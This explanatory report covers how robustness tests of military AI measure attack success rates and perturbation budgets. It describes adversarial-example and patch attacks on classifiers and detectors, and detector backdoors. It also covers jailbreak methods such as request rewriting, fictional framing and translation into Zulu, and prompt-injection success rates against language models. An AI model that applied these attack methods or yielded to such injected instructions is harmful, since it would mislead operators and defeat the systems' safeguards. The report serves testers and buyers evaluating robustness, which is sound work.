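# Perturbation budgets and attack success rates in robustness testing of military AI

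## What attack success rates and perturbation budgets measure

Robustness testing measures how well an AI system works while someone is trying to make it fail. Testers report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker caused the intended failure, or as robust accuracy, the share of inputs the system still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. This limit is the perturbation budget, usually written epsilon or ε. In a typical result, from the documentation of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image-recognition models that resist such attacks, one model "achieves 59.53% robust accuracy evaluated with AA under eps=8/255". The budget here is 8/255, in a measure called L-infinity.

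The model is a classifier, which takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of colour pictures measuring 32 by 32 pixels, and the list has ten labels: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. It computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. A surveillance or targeting system would more often contain a detector, which searches a larger scene and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A detector can miss a vehicle, put the box in the wrong place or report a vehicle on an empty road, so an attack success rate against a detector needs a longer definition of failure.

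"AA" is AutoAttack, a package of four attack programs that run in sequence, each on the images that the model still classified correctly after the earlier attacks. The 59.53% is the share of test images that the model classified correctly after all four. Carlini's *Initial Query*, a web page with a copy of the leaderboard, lists the same model at 89.69% on unaltered images. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) gives an average of 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at this budget, with the best at 75.28%. A score near 60% is therefore a little better than usual for a model trained specifically to withstand attack.

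Nobody can check every permitted alteration of an image, so Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, treat a score like this as an upper bound that a better attack could lower. Converting the score into an attack success rate also requires choosing which images to count. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide the attacker's successes by the number of all test inputs, which makes the rate here 40.47%. Testers who leave out the images that the model got wrong before any attack would get a different rate from the same test.

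### Adversarial examples, and why the attacker needs a limit

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that a well-known classifier labelled correctly and searched for tiny changes that would make it give a different label, which they had chosen. In one set, the classifier labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The paper prints the changes at ten times their real strength so that readers can see them.

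Adversarial changes to an input are very different from the effects of bad weather or a noisy sensor. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes found by their search were about one-sixteenth as strong and reduced accuracy to zero. Good results in fog and low light are therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand attacks.

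In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain how small changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. These shifts all push the total in the same direction, moving it by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 values and an ε of 8/255, the total moves by about 96 average weights, though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random shifts would mostly cancel out. Modern classifiers are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like linear models for the same attack to work.

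A perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an image, so that the correct answer stays the same while the attacker tries to change the model's answer. Without a limit the test would be pointless, because the attacker could always win by destroying the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can shift every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any image a uniform grey. An attacker could also paste in a photograph of a truck, and a classifier that then answered "truck" would be right.

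### The attack as a search problem

Write x for the image as a list of values between 0 and 1, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ (delta) that meets three conditions:

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1
- f(x + δ) ≠ y

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single number for their size. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images for which the attacker finds no such δ.

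An attacker who has the model's internals can search in small steps, using a method called projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from a random change within the budget, computes which direction of change in each input value increases the model's error, moves every value a little in that direction, pulls back any value that has gone beyond ε, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues used up to 20 steps of two brightness levels each, within a budget of eight levels. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are refinements of this method.

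Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong answer and searched for the smallest δ that produces it. Researchers still use both versions, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes as "constrained" (fixed budget) and "optimized" (smallest change) perturbations. A fixed budget gives a success rate at one ε, while the smallest-change version gives a size for every image. The success rate at any ε is then the share of images with sizes at or below it, and calculating that share across a range of ε gives a robustness curve. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Liang, Liang and colleagues searched for the smallest L-infinity change on 88 CIFAR-10 images against one hardened model. The median was about 0.025, or roughly six brightness levels out of 255, so at the customary eight levels the attack would succeed on more than half of those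 images.

### Four ways to size a change

A perturbation budget means little without its norm, because the four common norms can rank the same changes differently. Suppose an image has only four values. One attacker changes them by 0.02, −0.02, 0.02 and 0, and another changes a single value by 0.06. The first change is larger under L0, which counts the changed values (3 against 1). The second is larger under L2 (0.06 against about 0.035) and L∞ (0.06 against 0.02). Under L1, both changes measure 0.06.

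| Norm | How to compute it | Changes of 0.02, −0.02, 0.02, 0 | Changes of 0.06, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the changed values | 3 | 1 |
| L1 | Add up the sizes of the changes | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| L2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.035 | 0.06 |
| L-infinity | Take the largest single change | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An L-infinity budget limits how much each pixel can change, while an L0 budget limits how many pixels can change. An L-infinity limit of 0.03 therefore allows a faint change across the whole image but rules out a large change to a single pixel, and an L0 limit of 1 does the reverse.

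Budgets are written as fractions of 255 because computers store each brightness value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255, which testers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 (0.031) lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight levels, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests at five budgets from 2/255 (0.0078) to 32/255 (0.1255) and labels 8/255 "Medium", which describes only its place in that series.

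Papers write the same perturbation budget in different ways. Mądry and colleagues write 8/255 as ε = 8, and Liang and colleagues round it to 0.03. According to a note in the leaderboard copy on Carlini's page, one entry used 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues report an ε of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, but they had first rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this ε is not a tenth of the brightness range. Budgets are even harder to compare across norms. RobustBench's L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, much larger than 0.031, yet Bunzel calls it the weaker threat.

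### Where the customary budgets came from

The perturbation budget of 8/255 has little history behind it. Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of their image changes in L2 but set no budget. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) observes that they derived no threshold and judged more or less by eye that the changes were too small to alter what the picture showed.

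Goodfellow and colleagues made the only real argument for a particular budget. An 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should give the same answer for two images whose pixel values all differ by less than that. This argument supports using the L-infinity norm with a budget of about one brightness level. In the same paper, their ε of 0.007 for ordinary photographs corresponds to the smallest step in the stored image, but they also use much larger values, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for handwritten digits. They justify the 0.25 in a footnote, on the grounds that each pixel of a digit is essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits.

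Mądry and colleagues set the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They chose an L-infinity limit because the permitted changes should capture "perceptual similarity" and L-infinity was a natural candidate that others had recently studied, but they give no argument for the value itself. Their models became standard targets for new attacks, and later researchers kept the same budget. Croce and colleagues built it into the leaderboard, which uses 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR images, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They say they rely on thresholds from earlier literature, which researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same.

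Liang and colleagues looked for a justification of these values, "could not find rigorous answers", and suspect that the choices are "purely empirical". They add that the true-label argument would support other values just as well. That argument may not even hold at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, though the human study was small and the estimate is rough. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also calls the budget unrealistically strong, but because simple detection software flags nearly all the altered images.

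A shared budget lets researchers compare models, and almost any fixed value would do for that. But nobody derived the common value of 8/255 from what an enemy could do to an image, so a buyer shouldn't read it as a measure of enemy capability.

### The rest of the threat model

The budget is one part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and means. A white-box attacker is assumed to know the model completely, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can't see the internals and has to work from the model's outputs, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. The glossary of HEART, a test toolkit for US defence developers, describes one black-box attack, HopSkipJump, that needs only the labels the model returns.

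An attacker's knowledge of a network can greatly change the network's measured accuracy, even at a fixed perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% without an attack. At a budget of 8/255, it scored 45.8% against the strongest white-box attack, 64.2% against an attack built on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% against one built on a copy trained only on ordinary images. The white-box attack also ran for more steps than the other two, so knowledge does not explain quite all of the gap. Any of the three scores under attack could correctly be reported as the network's "robust accuracy at 8/255".

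Six questions recover the threat model behind a reported rate. The last column answers them for the 59.53% figure.

| Part | What to ask | RobustBench figure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which failure counts as a win for the attacker? | Any wrong label |
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know about the model? | Everything |
| Access | Where can the attacker intervene? | In the stored image, after the camera has done its work |
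| Perturbation | How far may the input change, and in which norm? | Every value by up to 8/255 (L-infinity) |
| Queries | How often may the attacker run inputs through the model while building the attack? | No limit that stands for an enemy; AutoAttack stops at preset iteration counts |
| Attempts | How often may the attacker use the finished attack? | Once per image |

A single attempt is enough on the leaderboard because Croce and colleagues admit only models without randomness. Such a model gives the same answer to the same image every time. A camera on a moving vehicle produces a slightly different image in every frame, so the number of attempts matters a lot there.

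The table also leaves out attacks that don't change the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the official US taxonomy for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In slides on the taxonomy, Vassilev's list of an attacker's possible capabilities includes query access and control over the training data, the model or the source code. An attack success rate at some ε doesn't measure vulnerability to any of these three kinds of control.

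### Why a military buyer meets these numbers

Defence testers get their tools from the same research community. HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, is part of the Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a programme that builds test software for military AI. IBM Research developed HEART from the original open-source toolbox. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, also points researchers to the original toolbox and to other products of GARD, a research programme on defending AI.

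The same conventions appear in the testing software. The example in HEART's *How to Create Defenses* outputs two lines, a clean accuracy of 0.75 and a robust accuracy of 0.33. The output does not include the norm, ε, or what the attacker knew. A tester who copies the figures into a report has to get these details from the attack's settings, and a contracting officer who sees only the report cannot look them up.

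Few field results exist to help interpret attack success rates from tests. DARPA's *SABER*, a programme to build a team that assesses military AI systems by attacking them, is based on the observation that researchers usually test attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. DARPA says the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

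## Finding out what a reported rate counts

Suppose a contractor tests a classifier on 1,000 images. The classifier labels 800 of them correctly before the attack and 500 afterwards, so its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 50%. The contractor could correctly report a 30-point drop in accuracy, an attack success rate of 37.5% or an error rate of 50%. The attack caused 300 errors, which is 30% of all the images but 37.5% of the 800 that the classifier first got right. The 50% error rate also includes the 200 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

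The RobustBench model that scores 89.69% on unaltered images and 59.53% under AutoAttack has three such figures too.

| Figure | How to compute it | 80% clean, 50% robust | RobustBench model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | Clean minus robust accuracy | 30 points | 30.2 points |
| ASR on inputs first classified correctly | The drop divided by clean accuracy | 37.5% | 33.6% |
| Error rate under attack | 100% minus robust accuracy | 50% | 40.5% |

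Cinà and colleagues divide by all the test inputs, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) leaves out images that the model got wrong before the attack, so that ordinary errors don't count as successful attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers attack success rates for comparing models because robust accuracy depends partly on how accurate a model was before the attack.

Leaving out the errors a model makes before the attack can make a poor model look better, though. If an attack cuts model A's accuracy from 90% to 45%, the attack success rate is 50%. If it cuts model B's accuracy from 50% to 45%, the rate is 10%. The models are equally accurate under attack, and A is much more accurate the rest of the time, but a buyer who saw only the attack success rates would choose B.

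The method of averaging can also change the reported rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks models that recognise targets in radar images, computes a rate for each class of target and then averages those rates. If a test set has 900 trucks and 100 missile launchers, all correctly recognised before the attack, and the attack works on 10% of the trucks and 90% of the launchers, the average over classes is 50% and the average over images is 18%. Neither average shows the 90% rate for launchers, so a buyer who cares about launchers needs the rate for that class.

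The number of cases tested matters most when the reported rate is zero. A system that fails in 1% of cases would get through 50 cases without a failure about 60% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs 299 cases to bring that chance below 5%. The calculation assumes roughly independent cases, so it would not apply to 299 near-copies of one photograph.

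### What the attacker has to achieve

For a classifier, *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) defines an untargeted rate, which counts any wrong label, and a targeted rate, which counts only the label the attacker chose. Every targeted success is also a wrong label, so the targeted rate can't be higher on the same outputs. Which rate matters depends on the attacker's goal. A tank crew that wants its vehicle labeled a civilian bus gains little if the classifier labels it a different model of tank.

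*Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reports separate rates for three kinds of detector failure: missed objects, false objects and wrong labels. It divides the missed objects by the number of real objects, and the wrong labels by the number of boxes the detector drew, so a reader can't add the rates together.

Testers also disagree about whether to count objects or whole images. *DETOUR* (2026) studies a backdoor attack, which plants a hidden trigger in a detector for the attacker to set off later. When the goal is to make every object disappear, it counts an image as a success only if the detector misses all of them. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies self-driving cars, counts an image as a success if the detector misses even one pedestrian. If an attack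 hides one of four people in an image, the success rate for that image is 25% if the tester counts people, 0% under the rule in *DETOUR* and 100% under the rule of Cao and colleagues. In video, testers can also count frames.

### The two settings behind a detector's rate

The operator of a detector picks a confidence threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it. An attacker can hide a vehicle by pushing its score below the threshold, so a higher threshold makes hiding easier and planting a false object harder. The threshold also affects benchmark scores when there is no attacker. The detector in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) scored 55.4% on a standard benchmark at a threshold of 0.001, 50.3% at 0.1 and 40.9% at 0.5.

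The overlap rule determines whether a predicted box is close enough to the object to count as finding it. Testers usually measure overlap as intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, and usually require at least 0.5. Cao and colleagues object that this threshold exaggerates the danger of many attacks. If a patch makes the detector draw a box around only the top half of a pedestrian, the overlap falls below 0.5 and the attack counts as a success, although a car would still brake. They count a success only when no box touches the pedestrian. Tests for false objects may use a much looser rule. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches, counts any detection that overlaps the patch by at least 0.10 with a confidence above 0.30.

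Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, show how much the overlap rule can matter. They digitally pasted a patch onto pictures of people and asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, to draw a box around the person. With the usual rule of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 20.1% of images against Qwen3-VL-2B and 57.7% against InternVL3-2B. With a rule of 0.9, the rates were 95.6% and 62.8%, reversing which model looked safer. Qwen3-VL-2B always drew a box, but the stricter rule rejected nearly all of them. InternVL3-2B usually drew none, which counts as a successful attack under any overlap rule.

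Liang, Luo and Yuan consider a missing box the less dangerous failure because the software that receives the output can detect that the box is missing. This makes sense in their test, where every picture contained exactly one person. On a surveillance feed, though, an empty road also normally produces no box, so nobody would notice the failure.

A buyer should probably choose the overlap rule based on how the box will be used. If the box only directs an operator's attention to part of a scene, covering half a vehicle is enough. If a weapon takes its aim point from the box, an overlap of 0.5 may be far too loose.

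A drop in a detector's benchmark score differs from an attack success rate. The standard score, mean average precision, falls when the detector misses objects and also when it draws surplus boxes. *BadDet+* (2026) reported both measures for an earlier backdoor attack. Against one detector, the attack cut mean average precision to 3.75 out of 100, which looks like near-total success, but its attack success rate was 44.35%.

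### When two rates can be compared

A buyer with two bids will want to compare their attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) examines when such comparisons are sound. Its examples are jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a language model to comply with requests it should refuse, but its core argument doesn't depend on the input being text.

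Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates how patients in general would do. The threat model defines that probability by stating what counts as success, the attacker's goals and the conditions the attacker works under. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts into one result. Two rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate measures its own probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another is incoherent, and enrolling more patients would not help.

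Their main case is a published comparison of two jailbreaks against Llama 2 13B-Chat, an open language model from Meta. It gave a success rate of 0.89 for a new method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for a rival, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the testers ran a 500-step search for a string of characters to add to each request, then generated a single answer. For Generation Exploitation, they did not change the request but varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. They generated eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge model decided whether it was a success. The 0.31 therefore measures how often a single answer succeeds, while the 0.89 roughly measures how often at least one of 392 does.

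The size of this advantage is easy to work out. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 392, (0.99)^392 is about 0.02, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.98. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries will therefore almost always count as a success if the tester looks at 392 answers, although it would almost always fail if the tester looked at only one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives the rival 392 chances, using strings from its own search.

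The formula holds for a single input, or for many inputs that are all equally hard. It can be far off when applied to an average over inputs that differ in difficulty. If attacks succeed 2% of the time on half the inputs and never on the other half, the average is 1%. The formula then gives a rate of 98% after 392 attempts, but the actual rate is 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier findings that the average over many prompts climbs more slowly than the formula, following a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that no fixed power law fits either. A tester who needs the rate at 100 attempts should run 100 attempts instead of estimating it from fewer.

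Changing the number of attempts can change which attack looks best. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreaks on one model. A method that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request, and a method that wraps the request in a fictional scene scored 32% with one answer. When both could use up to five answers, the rewriting method scored 16% and the fictional scene 66%. The change also cut the rewriting method from five searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

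### The rate without an attack

Repeated attempts also produce successes that the attack did not cause. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and put them, unmodified, to a smaller version of Llama 2. They drew 50 answers to each request at a setting that makes the output very random, and 83% of the requests got at least one successful answer. The original comparison had reported 31% for the unmodified requests, with one answer each, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%, less than the 83% from repeating the unmodified requests.

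Some of these "successes" were also harmless. One of the supposedly forbidden requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

Patch tests also need a baseline, because anything worn on the chest hides part of a person. Liang, Luo and Yuan count only the images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain gray square the same size as the patch.

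### Errors in judging success

With a classifier, a program decides whether an attack succeeded by comparing two labels, and the main source of error is an attack that changes what the picture really shows. With a language model, somebody has to read the answer, and testers usually give the job to another model. Chouldechova and colleagues write the rate that a tester should expect to measure as:

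measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 0.6 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of the successes on the first system and wrongly accepts 30% of its failures, against 76% and 16% on the second. A buyer would see a 14-point gap between two equally vulnerable systems. A tester who has measured the judge's errors on each system can calculate the true rate as α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

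Real judges can be much further off. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and translates the answers back. Its measured success rate was 96.0% when a program checked the answers for standard refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether they were specific and convincing. On one of the three models they tested, 31 of the 50 final answers only repeated the request in English, so they contained no refusal but were useless.

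Each repeated attempt gives a judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would report a success for about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if every attempt had failed.

### Attempts as the budget for language models

All the images within epsilon of the original form an Lp ball, and the attacker may choose any of them. Text has no natural equivalent. A language model's input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there is no token a hundredth of the way from "friendly" to "hostile". A tester could limit the number of changed words, much as L0 limits the number of changed pixels, but that number can be a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" can reverse an order, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact.

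For a decision aid built on a language model, such as a tool that summarises intelligence reports, the limit on the number of attempts plays much the same role as epsilon does for images. The success rate rises with the limit, so a single figure means little unless the reader knows the limit. VentureBeat reported an example from tests that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The tests used prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing another task. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

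If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, the cumulative success rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. It was only 78.6% at the 200th, presumably because some test scenarios were much harder than others, so nobody could have calculated the 200-attempt rate from the first-attempt rate.

Some attack success rates for language models are the share of attempts that succeed, instead of the share of goals achieved. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker with 392 independent attempts would have about an 86% chance of at least one success.

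A limit on attempts can't completely replace epsilon, because epsilon is also meant to keep the correct answer the same. A count of attempts doesn't do this, so with text the judge has to decide what the right answer was. The count should reflect how the tool works in service. An enemy who can plant documents for it to read gets roughly one attempt per document, plus any queries used beforehand to build the attack.

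### Questions to put to whoever reports a rate

- How many cases did you attack, and did you include those the system got wrong before the attack?
- Does the rate count objects, images, attacker's goals or single attempts, and how did you average it?
- Exactly which failure counted as a success?
- For a detector, what were the confidence threshold and the overlap rule, and will the fielded system use the same ones?
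- How many attempts did the attacker get at each case, and was one success enough?
- How often did the same failure occur without the attack, given as many attempts?
- Who or what judged success, and how often was the judge wrong on this particular system?
- Can we have the record of every attempt? Chouldechova and colleagues found that without detailed records it is often impossible to recalculate a rate afterwards.

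## Checking how the rate changes with the size and norm of the perturbation

A contractor could report the attack success rate at only one perturbation budget. Suppose a classifier gets 60% of its test images right at 8/255. At 12/255 it might still get 50% right, or only 20%, and nobody could tell which from the single score. A robustness curve would show this, because it plots accuracy over a range of budgets.

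### The robustness curve

Write d(x) for the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong about an image x, in whichever norm the test uses. If the classifier gets the image wrong without any attack, d(x) is 0. The height of the curve at a budget ε is then:

ρ(ε) = (images with d(x) > ε) / (all images)

Suppose a test has ten images, and the smallest changes that cause a misclassification are 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 20 brightness levels. Eight are above 0, so accuracy without an attack is 80%. Six are above 4, four are above 8 and one is above 16, so robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255. At 8/255, the attack succeeds on four of the eight images that the classifier first got right, so the attack success rate is 50%.

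Every change that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255, so the true curve can only stay level or fall as ε grows.

The same construction should work for a detector once the tester defines failure. If failure means that no box above the confidence threshold covers the vehicle, each vehicle has a smallest perturbation that hides it. But all the measured curves below come from classifiers.

### How a minimum-norm attack estimates the curve

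Projected gradient descent keeps ε fixed and looks for any change within it that works. A minimum-norm attack moves the limit during the search. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned one of AutoAttack's programs into an attack of this kind. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Treat the classifier as linear near the image, estimate how large a change would produce a wrong answer, and use that size as the first limit.
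2. Move the input values in the direction that increases the model's error, and pull back whatever exceeds the limit.
3. If the altered image fools the classifier, record the change if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the limit towards its size. If the classifier still answers correctly, raise the limit.
4. Repeat, adjusting the limit by less and less. At set checkpoints, halve the step size and restart from the best altered image found so far.
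5. Return the size of the smallest change that worked.

Liang and colleagues describe two older ways to find the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier. One minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. The other uses a flat approximation of the boundary between right and wrong answers at each step, and moves to the nearest point on it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used a simpler procedure, running a fixed-budget attack repeatedly and finding the smallest successful ε by binary search. If the attack works at 8/255, the tester tries 4/255, then 6/255 if that fails, and so on.

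None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. But every change they return does fool it, so the smallest one can't be larger. The estimated curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues run several attacks on each image and keep the smallest change that any of them finds.

The tester gets a score at a single ε by counting the images whose recorded change is larger than ε. AutoAttack estimates the same point on the curve with ε fixed from the start, so the two results can differ slightly. For one CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, AutoAttack gave 66.5% and the combined minimum-norm attacks gave 66.7%.

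### Rankings that reverse

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) was an early demonstration of why it matters to test more than one perturbation budget. It reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at only one budget, five at a few, and five across a wide range.

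They then tested five CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture but different training. Ordinary training does not account for attacks. Adversarial training (AT) trains the model on attacked images. The KW method trains it to reduce a calculated upper limit on the error that any permitted change could cause. MMR + AT combines adversarial training with a method that pushes the boundaries between labels away from the training images. MMR-UNIV pushes the boundaries away for two norms at once. The table gives robust error, the share of test images that the attacker can make the model get wrong, so lower is better.

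| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AT | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR + AT | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training (AT) is the best of the five models at 1/255 and the worst of the four hardened models at 8/255. The seller of either AT or KW could truthfully report that their model did better, because AT beat KW by five points at 1/255 and KW beat AT by 19 points at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10.

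These were small networks with two convolutional layers, and even the best failed on 73% of images at 8/255. Risse and colleagues used one attack program per norm, so the true errors may be higher. The one-point gap between AT and MMR-UNIV at 8/255 therefore means little. The swing between AT and KW is much larger and harder to explain by a weak attack.

They also prove that for any two lists of budgets with no value in common (such as 2 and 6 levels, and 4 and 8 levels), one can construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. Because the data is artificial, the proof doesn't show how often real models behave like this. It does show that a ranking at a few tested budgets is not guaranteed to hold at the budgets in between.

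Testing at a few well-spaced budgets is still useful to a buyer, because a model's true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. If it is 60% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, it must be between 40% and 60% at 6/255, though this doesn't settle how the model ranks against a rival at that budget.

### Training to the threshold

Adversarial training needs an ε too, and developers usually train at the value they expect to be tested at. A model can then learn to resist changes up to that size but gain very little resistance to larger ones. Suppose two classifiers both have 60% accuracy under attack at 8/255. If the first loses 2.5 points with each further brightness level and the second loses ten, their accuracy at 12/255 is 50% and 20%. They tie in a test at 8/255, but an enemy who can make slightly larger changes will find the second much easier to beat.

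Training to the threshold can show up on a curve as a change in slope at the training ε. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for four models trained with MMR + AT, each on a different dataset. The models for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing were both trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and both curves change slope at about 0.1. They report no such change for the traffic-sign model, trained at 4/255, or the CIFAR-10 model, trained at 2/255. They say the change in slope could be a sign of overfitting to the threshold, but seeing it in two of four curves isn't enough to confirm that.

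A buyer can check for the same drop by asking for the ε used in training and for a curve that runs well past it, perhaps to twice that value. A curve that stops at the training ε can't show the drop.

### Thirty models in four norms

The largest recent study of whole curves is by Scionis and colleagues, from July 2026. They measured curves in the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms for 30 publicly available hardened models (20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet), using 1,000 images for each model and norm.

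For each norm they started with a pool of minimum-norm attacks, including repeat runs from random starting points and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. A selection procedure then gave computing time to whichever attack improved the estimate most per extra query. It stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, producing small, medium and large versions of the test. A query here is one forward or backward pass through the model by a tester with full access to it. The query count measures the computation the test uses, which is different from the query budget of an enemy who can only feed inputs to the system. They chose the attacks using 17 of the models and checked them on the other 13, where the attacks worked almost equally well.

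To compare their method with AutoAttack, they scored each by how close its curve came to the lowest curve the whole pool could produce. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines, which adds some error. With 12,000 queries, their attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 check models in L1, on 12 in L2 and on ten in L-infinity.

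The advantage was smaller at the single budgets that leaderboards use. In L-infinity, their attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models, and AutoAttack's robust accuracies were 0.2 points lower on average. In L2, their attacks did at least as well on all 13, with robust accuracies 1.5 points lower on average. The largest gap was for an ImageNet model that scored 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under theirs. The usual L-infinity scores are therefore fairly reliable, while some L2 scores slightly overstate robustness.

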